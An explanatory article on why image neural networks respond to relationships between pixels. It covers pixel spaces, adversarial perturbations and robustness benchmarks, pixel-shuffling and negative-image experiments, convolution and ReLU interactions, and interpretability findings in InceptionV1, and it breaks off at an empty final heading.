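# Why image models treat pictures as relationships between pixels rather than individual pixel values

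## What does a model receive, and what is a relationship between pixels?

An image model is a computer program that takes in a digital picture and returns a label such as "golden retriever", a caption, or a list of numbers for another program to use. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from example pictures rather than set by a programmer. People often say these networks treat a picture as relationships between pixels rather than as individual pixel values, which is partly right but imprecise. Turning up the brightness of a dog photograph changes almost every stored number, yet it is still a photograph of a dog, and a useful model should give the same answer for both versions. But a network has only the pixel values to work with, so whether it "uses relationships instead" depends heavily on what counts as a relationship.

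### A picture as a list, and as a point

A digital image is a grid of small squares called pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A small sample picture in Runestone Academy's *Understanding Image Representation* has 200 columns and 300 rows, so it contains 60,000 pixels and 180,000 numbers. Each number normally runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum), and software often divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Here, "pixel value" means one of these numbers, the value of one colour channel at one position.

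Most networks take pictures of a fixed size, so a program first shrinks or crops the original. A very common size is 224 by 224 pixels. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) lists it as the native input size for the mid-sized versions of CLIP, DINO and DINOv3, three widely used image networks. With three color values per pixel, a picture of this size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

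The program usually also normalises the colours before passing them to the network. In the set-up that *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) describes for DINOv3, it uses the mean and standard deviation supplied with the model or, if there are none, those of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. These constants are the same for every picture, so they only shift and rescale the values. A dark photograph still arrives as a list of low numbers, so the network receives information about absolute brightness.

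Listed in a fixed order, the 150,528 values form a vector. This vector is a point in space, and each value is the coordinate on one axis. A grey image of three pixels would be a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. A colour image of the usual size is a point in a space with 150,528 axes, called the input space. In both spaces, the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values, so two images are close together when their values nearly agree position by position.

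Distance in pixel space is a rather poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, point out that views of one object from different angles can lie relatively far apart in pixel space while sharing a label. The list of pixel values also leaves out which pixels are neighbours, something a person sees immediately. As the pattern-recognition site 37steps explains, pixels 1 and 2 may touch in the picture while pixels 1 and 3 do not, but all three axes are at right angles to each other, so a single vector doesn't show which pair touches. Someone who didn't know which axis matched which position could only work it out from many pictures, by checking which values tend to rise and fall together. For small grey images of 256 by 256 pixels, that means a table of correlations with roughly 65,000 rows and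 as many columns.

### The other high-dimensional space

A network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (the constants set by training), adds the products in many combinations, and usually applies a simple non-linear step to the sums. Each resulting number is an activation. A layer's activations together form its representation of the picture. The final representation, the vector that other programs use, is an embedding.

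A classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class from the pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score.

A feature is a property of the picture that the network represents, such as a vertical edge or fur. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that each feature has its own activation. They compared the images that most strongly drove a single unit in a late layer with those that most strongly drove a random mixture of units, and the two sets looked about equally coherent. They judged this by eye, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the now usual practice of treating a feature as a direction in the representation, which may or may not line up with any one activation.

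The vision transformer is the design behind many current image networks. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and use one learned set of weighted sums to turn each patch into a vector, called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel picture gives 196 patches of 768 pixel values each. In the smallest of their three models, a token also has 768 numbers, so the network begins with 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers for the patches, exactly as many as the picture had. The larger models use 1,024 or 1,280 numbers per token, so they begin with more than the picture had. The big reduction comes at the end, when the network reduces the picture to one vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues get this vector from an extra token that starts with no picture content and whose final state represents the whole image.

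The length of this last vector varies between models. *JLD* (2026) gives 384 for the small version of DINOv2. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) gives 1,152 for the image encoder SigLIP and 3,584 for the vectors it takes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes both pictures and text. The largest network in *DINOv3* (2025) has an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The main crops in its training were 256 pixels on a side, so each had 48 pixel values for every number in the embedding.

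People who call images "high-dimensional" may mean either the input space or the representation. The input space has 150,528 axes, each with a fixed meaning, such as the green value at row 12, column 40. The representation has hundreds or thousands of axes, whose meanings result from training. People who say that similar objects "sit close together in high-dimensional space" are talking about the representation, while those who worry about faint changes spread over a huge number of dimensions are talking about the input space.

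### Small changes and how to measure them

Since a picture is a vector, a change to it is also a vector. A perturbation is a deliberate change, made up of 150,528 small amounts, some positive and some negative, that a program adds to the pixel values. Researchers commonly measure its size in two ways. One is the largest change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$ for a perturbation $\delta$. The other is its Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which is the ordinary distance between the old point and the new one.

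Euclidean length and the largest change to any single value can rank two changes to a picture in opposite orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224×224-pixel picture by 4/255 (four brightness steps) has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. Turning one black pixel white has a length of only about 1.7 because just three values change, but each of those changes is about 64 times larger. A limit of 4/255 on the largest change therefore allows a faint adjustment to the whole picture but doesn't allow the white pixel.

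Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial example" for a picture with a hardly perceptible perturbation that makes a network misclassify it. The perturbation changes the model's answer but would not change a person's. For a picture $x$, they searched for the perturbation $r$ of least Euclidean length that makes the classifier give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label, with all values still between 0 and 1. The American standards agency NIST (2025) classifies making such pictures as an "evasion attack", in which the attacker changes only the trained model's input.

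A size limit stands in for that second condition, since nobody can ask a person about every possible perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for models built to resist these attacks, use limits from earlier literature that should leave the true label unchanged. For ImageNet, the largest change allowed is 4/255. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, it is 8/255, with a separate ranking for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of such a photograph changes each value by a little over two brightness steps. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a broader sense.

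Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit, while clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the pictures are unaltered. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack can lower the figure but not raise it. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures where the previous ones failed.

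Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for *RobustBench* models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a perturbation size of 4/255. One model classified 69.6% of the untouched pictures correctly, 48.4% under a single attack of 100 steps, and 42.4% under AutoAttack, so using only the single attack would have overstated its robustness by six points. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard, which were trained specifically to withstand such perturbations, average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy.

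### What "relationship" can mean

Any relationship between pixels is itself computed from pixel values, so the claim that image models rely on relationships is about which functions of those values their answers depend on. The claim could be false, because a model could rely on a function that isn't relational, such as average brightness. Each pixel adds its own share to the total regardless of the other pixels' values or positions, and a program that used only average brightness might tell day from night quite well.

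On the relational side, the word covers at least three things: comparison, arrangement and interaction.

A filter is a small set of weights that a network applies to neighbouring pixels. A simple filter might compare two pixels side by side by subtracting the left value from the right. It gives 50 for the pair (100, 150) and also for (180, 230), the same step in a much brighter part of the picture, because the output depends only on the difference between the two values. Lighting can still affect that difference. Halving the light turns the first pair into (50, 75), which halves the output to 25.

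Real networks learn filters of broadly this kind. One example is AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of image models. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, the 96 filters in its first layer include detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs that contrast one colour with another. Training produced these filters purely by reducing classification errors. Unlike in the two-pixel filter, the positive and negative weights in a learned filter may not cancel exactly, in which case its output still depends partly on absolute pixel values.

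Arrangement is about which parts lie where, and a program can compare pixels throughout a picture without measuring it. Suppose a program adds up the sizes of all the differences between neighbouring pixels. If the picture is cut into large blocks and put back together in the wrong order, the total hardly changes, because most neighbours are still neighbours. A thought experiment from 37steps tests something else, whether a classifier uses the fact that some pixels are neighbours. The pixels of all the pictures, training and test alike, are shuffled in the same way. The distances between pictures in input space stay exactly the same, so a classifier that works from those distances gives the same answers as before. Such a classifier never used that fact. It may still depend on which value sits at which position, and it would very likely fail if only the test pictures were shuffled.

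Interaction is the strictest sense of "relationship". Two pixels interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, so their joint effect on the output is not just the sum of their separate effects. The subtracting filter compares two pixels, but they do not interact, because the output is a weighted sum with weights of −1 and +1. Raising the right-hand value by 10 raises the output by 10, whether the left-hand value is 20 or 200.

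This changes if the network replaces negative outputs with zero, which is among the most common non-linear steps. Adding 10 to the right-hand pixel raises the output from 50 to 60 when the pixels start at (100, 150), but when they start at (200, 150), the output stays at zero. The effect of the right-hand pixel now depends on the left-hand one, so the two interact.

Two pixel values can interact in a unit that doesn't compare them. For example, a unit might output 1 when both values exceed 200 and 0 otherwise. The values interact, because adding a separate effect for each pixel can't reproduce this output. But the unit depends on their absolute levels, not the difference between them. It responds to (205, 255) and not to (100, 150), although the difference is 50 in both pairs.

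This is why a single experiment rarely settles the whole claim. Brightening a picture tests whether the model compares pixels, but a model that passes may still ignore their layout. Cutting pictures up and rearranging the pieces tests whether arrangement matters. Neither test shows whether the model's output is a sum of separate contributions. Finding that out requires measuring joint effects directly.

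## Which says more about a picture, the pixel values or their arrangement?

### Why one value is weak evidence

A camera records roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the surface's reflectance, the fraction of light it sends back. Suppose a wall has a dark stripe beside a light one that reflects three times as much. In dim light the stripes might give pixel values of 20 and 60. With three times as much light they give 60 and 180. The ratio between the stripes is 3 in both photographs, but the value 60 comes from the light stripe in the first and the dark stripe in the second, so a program that had only this value could not tell which stripe it came from.

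The difference between the two pixels grows from 40 to 120 as the light gets brighter, so a filter that subtracts one from the other would give a constant output only if it worked on logarithms, because log 60 − log 20 and log 180 − log 60 both equal log 3. Most image files also store light on a curved scale, roughly as a power $\gamma$ of its intensity. The stored ratio is then no longer 3, but it is still the same in dim and bright light, because multiplying the light from surfaces $a$ and $b$ by any factor $k$ gives $(kb)^\gamma/(ka)^\gamma = (b/a)^\gamma$. The ratio does change when a value reaches the maximum of 255 and can't rise any further.

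Two pixels are better evidence than one, but a ratio of 3 doesn't prove that there are two stripes, because the edge of a shadow on a plain wall could produce the same two values. To tell shadow from paint, a program needs to use more of the picture, for example by checking whether the same dark edge continues across the floor.

A single pixel value carries some information, especially if the program also knows the pixel's position. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) gives the example of a very bright pixel in the upper right corner of a picture. That pixel may well be sky, and if so, nearby pixels are probably bright too.

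### What nearby pixels have in common

That guess works because photographs contain large areas of similar colour. The usual measure of this similarity is the covariance between two pixel positions. To compute it over a large collection of pictures, a program subtracts each position's average from its value in each picture, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products. The covariance is positive when both pixels tend to be above or below average together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when the two values rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

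Correlation is strong between neighbours and falls with distance. The vision researcher D. L. Ruderman, whose work *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts, explained the fall by the fact that objects hold together in space. He compared the average squared difference between two points on the same object, $D_{\text{same}}$, with that between points on different objects, $D_{\text{diff}}$. If $p(x)$ is the share of pairs at distance $x$ that lie on one object, the average over all pairs is

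$$D(x) = p(x)\,D_{\text{same}}(x) + (1-p(x))\,D_{\text{diff}}(x).$$

Two pixels nearly always belong to the same object if they are adjacent, but rarely if they are on opposite sides of a photograph. The average difference between adjacent pixels is therefore close to the small $D_{\text{same}}$.

Correlation also limits how much information a pixel adds to its neighbour's. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.95, for example, the best linear prediction of one from the other accounts for $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of its variance. Most of the new information in the second pixel is in how it differs from the first.

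The power spectrum is another way to describe the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, from waves as wide as the frame to waves two pixels wide, and the power spectrum records how strong they are at each frequency. In natural images the strength falls as the frequency rises, as *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows for CIFAR-10, so values change slowly from pixel to pixel. The paper also relies on translation invariance, which means that over a large and varied collection, two neighbouring pixels have the same covariance on the left of the picture as on the right. These statistics depend on where the pixels lie relative to each other, and hardly at all on where the pair sits in the frame.

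Statistics of pairs still leave out nearly everything a person would call the content of a picture. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* compares CIFAR-10 photographs with fractal noise, a random cloudy pattern. For 32 randomly chosen waves, the table of how their strengths vary together is very similar for the two, although people can easily tell the images apart. A power spectrum records the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up, and sharp edges and shapes such as wheels depend on that alignment. Correlation between neighbours therefore explains why one pixel value adds little information, but a network that used only average pairwise correlations would be bad at recognising trucks.

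### A picture moved by one pixel

Distance in input space compares values position by position, so shifting a picture even slightly can produce a large distance. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels might consist of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Moving it one pixel to the right changes every value by the maximum amount, so the distance between the original and the shifted copy is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, the largest possible between two pictures of this size. A plain grey picture, with 0.5 everywhere, is only 194 from the original, so by this measure it is more similar to the striped picture than the shifted copy is.

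Ordinary photographs are smoother, so a shift changes their pixel values less, but the change is still large. If each value has variance $\sigma^2$ and neighbours have correlation $\rho$, the average squared difference between neighbours is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.95, both assumed for illustration, a shift by one pixel changes a typical value by about 0.08, or 20 brightness steps. Over the whole picture, this adds up to a distance of about 31, five times the distance from changing every value by 4/255. Brightening every value by 20 steps gives about the same distance, and so does adding or subtracting 20 steps at random, which covers the picture in visible grain. A person would hardly notice the shift, would notice the brightening but not mind it, and would probably call the grainy picture damaged.

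### The same values in a different order

Shuffling a picture's pixels keeps every value but destroys their arrangement. How much this reduces a network's performance depends heavily on whether all the pictures get the same shuffle.

If every picture's pixels are shuffled in the same way, no information is lost, since anyone who knew the new order could put them back. A fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel, doesn't need the original order. Each of these units computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. If a permutation $P$ moves the pixels, moving the weights in the same way leaves the sum unchanged, because $(Pw)\cdot(Px) = w\cdot x$. Training starts from random weights that favour no particular order, so it should work just as well on shuffled pictures as on the originals.

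A convolutional network applies small filters to squares of adjacent pixels, with the same weights everywhere in the picture. In an ordinary photograph, a 3-by-3 square often contains part of an edge. After the pixels are shuffled, it contains nine pixels from all over the picture, and the next square contains nine others that are related in a different way. The information is still there, but the network's design makes it hard to extract.

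Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained both designs on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their fully connected network had a test error of 0.031–0.034 on the original pictures and 0.032–0.034 when every picture's pixels were shuffled in the same way. The error of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, rose from 0.014–0.025 to 0.041–0.060. The ranges come from different training settings. The convolutional network therefore did better than the fully connected one on the original pictures but worse on the shuffled ones.

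With independent random permutations, the error rose to between 0.44 and 0.46 for ResNet-50 and to 0.49 or 0.50 for the fully connected network. Zhang and Louis call an error of about 0.5 near random guessing, which fits a task with two classes, since guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 0.9. They write of independent permutations for "train & test", which could mean one order for the training pictures and another for the test pictures, or a new order for every picture. The second reading is more likely because their upper bound on the error, which they compute from the training pictures alone, rises from 0.142 to 0.532 for the fully connected network. One shared order within the training set would have left it at 0.142.

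Shuffling each picture's pixels in a different order preserves only how many pixels have each value. With these digits shuffled that way, ResNet-50 did a few percentage points better than a coin toss, perhaps because some digits need more ink than others. With the arrangement intact, it got about 2% wrong. Handwritten digits are an extreme case, because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. Colour photographs would probably keep more of their content, since shuffling doesn't remove colours such as the blue of the sea.

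Even a shared shuffle does far more harm to photographs than to digits. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained a convolutional network on original and shuffled pictures, along with a fully connected network made of only its last layers. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10 he used Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes. The best test accuracies were:

| Pictures | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
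|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network scored almost 30 points higher than the fully connected network on the original photographs, but the shuffle eliminated that lead. The fully connected network stayed at 59.3% because it never used information about which pixels are neighbours, and neither does a classifier that works from distances in input space. It did need each input position to correspond to the same place in every picture, as Zhang and Louis's result with independent shuffles shows.

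Ivan also found signs that the shuffled pictures kept some usable structure. The convolutional network still did best on ships and cars and still confused cats with dogs. When he replaced its layers with two layers of filters that combine widely spaced pixels, accuracy on the shuffled photographs rose to 62%. In another test, he swapped each pixel only with one in a limited neighbourhood, and accuracy fell quickly as the neighbourhood grew.

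These networks were small, but the effect also appears at a much larger scale. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) built a network without convolution or attention. It turns patches into vectors, as a vision transformer does, then alternates between mixing information across patches and within each patch's vector. They trained it and a ResNet on 300 million pictures, then fitted a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each, using five labelled examples per class. When they trained on pictures with the patches reordered and the same shuffle applied to the pixels inside each patch, Mixer's results did not change, while the ResNet's dropped significantly. When they instead shuffled pixels across the entire picture, Mixer's performance fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%.

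Mixer's first step can adapt to a shuffle inside the patches if every patch is shuffled the same way, because the same rearranged weights then work for all of them. Shuffling the entire picture lowers Mixer's accuracy because it fills each patch with a different random scatter of pixels, and no single set of weights suits them all. So a network without convolution can still depend on nearby pixels being grouped together.

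Vision transformers follow the same pattern. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), a transformer did equally well on original and shuffled pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, while two convolutional networks were very sensitive to the shuffling. The shuffle moved square blocks at least as large as the transformer's patches, so every patch stayed whole. The transformer also learned from the training pictures which blocks belonged together. After the researchers undid the shuffle, the patterns of similarity between its learned position vectors were local again.

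*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that breaking up the patches by swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels lowered a mid-sized vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy by 25.2%. That many swaps can move nearly every pixel of a 224-by-224-pixel picture once. Removing all information about where the patches lie lowered accuracy by only 1.6%. For naming the main object in a photograph, the arrangement of pixels inside the patches mattered much more in this network than the arrangement of the patches.

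### The same arrangement with different values

Brightening a picture or lowering its contrast changes the pixel values but not their arrangement. Early networks handled such changes less well than people do. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested AlexNet and two other networks of the period against people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Nearly all the networks' training pictures had full contrast, and the paper suggested adding low-contrast pictures or building in a step that rescales contrast, as human vision does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy across 17 test sets of distorted pictures, so the early weakness wasn't a fixed property of neural networks.

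*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. It tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on the same multiple-choice questions with many kinds of altered picture. On the test set MMBench, these models score on average 46.7 points higher with the picture than without it, so altering the picture could lower their scores a lot. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points. A mild "glass blur", which mainly swaps nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1 points, although the pictures looked much less altered than the darkened ones. A strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered each model's score by between 23 and 29 points.

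Small changes to the arrangement can thus do more damage than large changes to the values. However, the strength of a distortion is a poor predictor of the damage, and glass blur is unusual even here because the mild version often did more damage than the strong one. Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur disrupts the patterns the models have learned to find inside patches, but they did not test this.

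Position within the frame also matters. Turning the pictures upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, even though every pixel kept its value and its neighbours.

The results for colour are more mixed. Converting the pictures to grey lowered the nine models' scores by 3.2 points on average, as did swapping the colour channels, which gives objects the wrong colours. Ivan's convolutional network did about 2% worse when he trained and tested it on a single colour channel. How much colour matters also depends on the model. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) recoloured pictures and then rebuilt them from the activations at successive stages of two networks. In DETR, which locates objects, the false colours faded almost completely over these stages, and its results did not suffer. In a vision transformer, the false colours were visible at every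 stage, and accuracy fell. This suggests that at least some networks keep the actual colours in their representation and use them.

A photographic negative is a much stricter test. It replaces each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with $1-x$. The difference between two pixels $a$ and $b$ becomes $(1-b)-(1-a) = -(b-a)$, so it keeps its size but changes sign. Every edge stays in place and keeps its strength, but its light and dark sides swap. A network that used only the positions and sizes of differences would do as well on negatives as on the originals.

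Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, found that convolutional networks trained on ordinary pictures often fail to recognize negatives. Accuracy fell from 99.21% to 34.65% on MNIST and from 98.54% to 12.66% on German traffic signs, where guessing would give about 4%. When ten people sorted the same kinds of sign using a chart of the classes, their accuracy fell only from 98.48% to 97.31%.

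The best CIFAR-10 network kept more of its accuracy, which fell from 84.01% to 47.88%. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to variety in the training pictures. Birds come in many colours, so a network learning to recognise them comes to rely less on any one colour, whereas signs of one type all look much the same. This explanation is plausible, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

Current models do better, but inverting the pictures still lowered the nine vision-language models' scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, about a fifth of what they gained from having the pictures. Part of the drop may come from changed answers rather than failed recognition. The negative of a red car is cyan, so a question about its colour no longer has the same right answer. But swapping the colour channels also makes colours wrong, and that lowered scores by only 3.2 points.

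A negative changes the pixels' absolute levels and ratios as well as the signs of the differences between them. The stripes with values 20 and 60 become 235 and 195, which no change in the lighting could produce. The inversion result alone can't separate these effects, but the other alterations help. Darkening changes the levels but keeps the order, so that whichever of two pixels was lighter is still at least as light as the other, and it lowered performance only slightly. Stretching the values to fill the full range also keeps the order within each colour channel, and it didn't lower performance at all. Solarising, which inverts only the brighter values and so reverses some comparisons, lowered performance by 5.6 points even in its mild form. This suggests that the models depend more on which of two pixels is lighter than on how light either one is. Order isn't all that matters, though,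 because equalising, which keeps the order but spreads the values evenly over the range, lowered performance by 3.5 points.

The direction of an edge is useful information in real photographs, where shadows are darker than their surroundings and pupils are darker than the whites of eyes. Networks learn to use it in training, and the usual ways of varying the training pictures don't necessarily change that. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training set, accuracy stayed at about 99% on ordinary digits but fell from 34.65% to 12.38% on negatives. Further training on negatives alone raised accuracy on negatives but lowered it on ordinary pictures, so the networks could learn the reversed edges but still depended on edge direction.

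## How do convolution and attention turn pixel values into relationships?

An image network can depend on the direction of an edge without being programmed to. The dependence comes partly from the arithmetic in the network's layers, which makes some comparisons between pixels easy to compute, and partly from training, which determines which of those comparisons the network uses. In most image networks, that arithmetic is convolution, attention or both.

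### One filter, worked through

For a grey picture, a filter three pixels wide and three pixels high has nine weights. This one responds to vertical edges:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A simple 3-by-3 convolution filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column. The network places the filter over a 3-by-3 square of pixels, multiplies each pixel value by the weight in the same position, and adds up the nine products. If every pixel is 100, the left column contributes −300 and the right column 300, so the output is 0. The output is also 0 if every pixel is 200. If each row of the square is (50, 50, 150), the left column contributes −150 and the right column 450, so the output is 300.

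Overall brightness has no effect here because the weights sum to zero. Adding $c$ to every pixel changes the output by $c$ times the sum of the weights. If the weights of a learned filter summed to 0.5, brightening the picture by 40 steps would raise the output by 20 everywhere.

The filter's outputs at all positions form a grid called a map. Each layer has many filters, each producing its own map. If the edge moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response to it moves the same distance in the map. A filter for colour pictures has 27 weights, nine per channel, whereas a unit in a fully connected network needs 150,528 for a picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

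### How a threshold makes pixels interact

So far the output is a weighted sum, so no two pixels interact. The network then adds a constant, called a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

Suppose the bias is −150 and the filter covers a square where every pixel is 100. Raising the top right pixel to 200 makes the weighted sum 100. Adding the bias gives −50, which ReLU changes to 0. Raising only the middle right pixel also gives 0, but raising both gives 200 − 150 = 50. Since neither pixel changes the output alone, the 50 comes entirely from their interaction. Raising all three pixels in the right column gives 150. The unit therefore responds to bright pixels that line up, even though its weights only add and subtract pixel values.

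ReLU also makes the unit sensitive to the direction of an edge. An edge that is light on the left and dark on the right gives −300, which becomes 0, so the network needs a second filter with the opposite signs to detect it. If $d$ is the output of the first filter without a bias, adding the two thresholded outputs gives

$$\max(0,d)+\max(0,-d)=|d|,$$

which is the strength of the edge regardless of which side is darker. Some units in the second layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, work roughly like this. If all the later layers of a network received only such sums, from filters whose weights cancel exactly, the network would give the same answer for a picture and its negative. The networks that Hosseini and colleagues tested often didn't, because they also relied on the direction of edges.

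### From edges to larger patterns

Many convolutional networks also use pooling, which typically divides each map into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. A block containing 0, 50, 0 and 0 becomes 50, and the result is the same if the edge moves slightly and the 50 appears in another corner of the block. If the edge moves into the next block, the response moves too. The pooled map therefore still shows that an edge is nearby, but with less precision about where it is.

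A 3-by-3 filter in the second layer covers 5 by 5 pixels of the picture, because each of its inputs covers 3 by 3. With pooling between the two layers, it covers 8 by 8. The area keeps growing in later layers, so units deep in the network can respond to large parts of a picture.

The second layer also differs in its inputs, which are edge strengths instead of pixel values. Each of its filters has a separate set of weights for each map from the first layer. A filter might detect a corner by having one positive weight for horizontal edges at the top of its square, another for vertical edges on the right, and a negative bias large enough that neither edge alone activates it. Moving the second weight to the left side would make the filter detect a different corner, so its response depends on which edges are present and where they lie relative to each other.

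### What researchers found inside InceptionV1

This account of edges combining into shapes is easy to make up, so it needs checking against trained networks. The most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the network's units and the weights between them, and found a family of units that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle.

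Curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve in this grid, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative at the same points. A curve detector therefore measures whether several edges have the orientations and positions that form a curve.

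In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested one of these units more thoroughly. They found that its response to artificial curves depended strongly on orientation but hardly at all on brightness, colour or texture. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. Those he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity, and many of the remaining pictures turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed. The unit's response was also rather fragile, since barely visible changes to the angle or radius of a drawn curve could shift it by several standard deviations.

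In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger test by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following their explanation of how the curve detectors work. The artificial units responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the learned ones, over a range of angles and radii. The explanation is therefore sufficient to produce most of the behaviour, although what the many smaller weights in the real network do remains unknown from this test.

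Some units compare textures. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred content on the other, as when a sharp object stands before an out-of-focus background. Their inputs fall into two groups, one that responds to fine patterns and one to coarse patterns. The weights from the two groups are nearly mirror images, so wherever one group excites the detector, the other inhibits it. The edge filter does the same subtraction with brightness levels instead of textures. In the next layer, units that detect object boundaries use these responses, mostly regardless of which side has the fine detail. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet and two other networks, always about a third of the way through.

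Later layers combine parts. One unit that detects cars gets positive input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its area and from window detectors at the top. For dogs, Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. Here the network detects how the parts are arranged, although some more direct connections bypass the two pathways. Olah and colleagues point out that it could have done something much simpler, such as detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any order.

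### The units that nobody could read

These examples might be misleading, because researchers tend to describe the units they understand. Many units respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. If the units that are hard to interpret mainly encoded absolute brightness or colour, these examples would make the network seem more relational than it is.

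A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such mixtures. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a long list,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the picture. A penalty in training keeps most of these strengths at zero, so that only a few features describe each part of a picture. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers, with lists two to eight times as long as the number of units. The family of curve detectors had gaps at certain angles, and some of the new features filled these gaps. One unit that responded to curves at two very different angles turned out to be mainly a mixture of two ordinary curve features. A third feature still responded to both angles, but it shrank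 as Gorton increased the penalty, which suggests that it was an artefact of the method.

Earlier researchers couldn't classify one unit in the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for gradual changes in brightness at various angles, contrasts between colours, and edges. All of these compare neighbouring areas, so at least this unit wasn't measuring absolute brightness. This is only one example, and Gorton describes the work as a very early report that doesn't try to show how general the pattern is.

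The method also missed some structure at first, because Gorton had trained the autoencoders for two of the layers on a single branch (a group of units with the same filter size). Gorton later found that many features were spread across branches, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features spread across layers.

Researchers still disagree about how typical InceptionV1's early units are. Olah and colleagues believe that most units, or at least most directions in a layer, are understandable, but they call their evidence from other networks anecdotal. *ESSI* (2026) treats the readable early layers of InceptionV1 as a lucky exception. There is strong evidence that convolutional networks contain edge and curve detectors, but nobody has shown that such comparisons between pixels account for most of what these networks compute.

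### Patches, projections and positions

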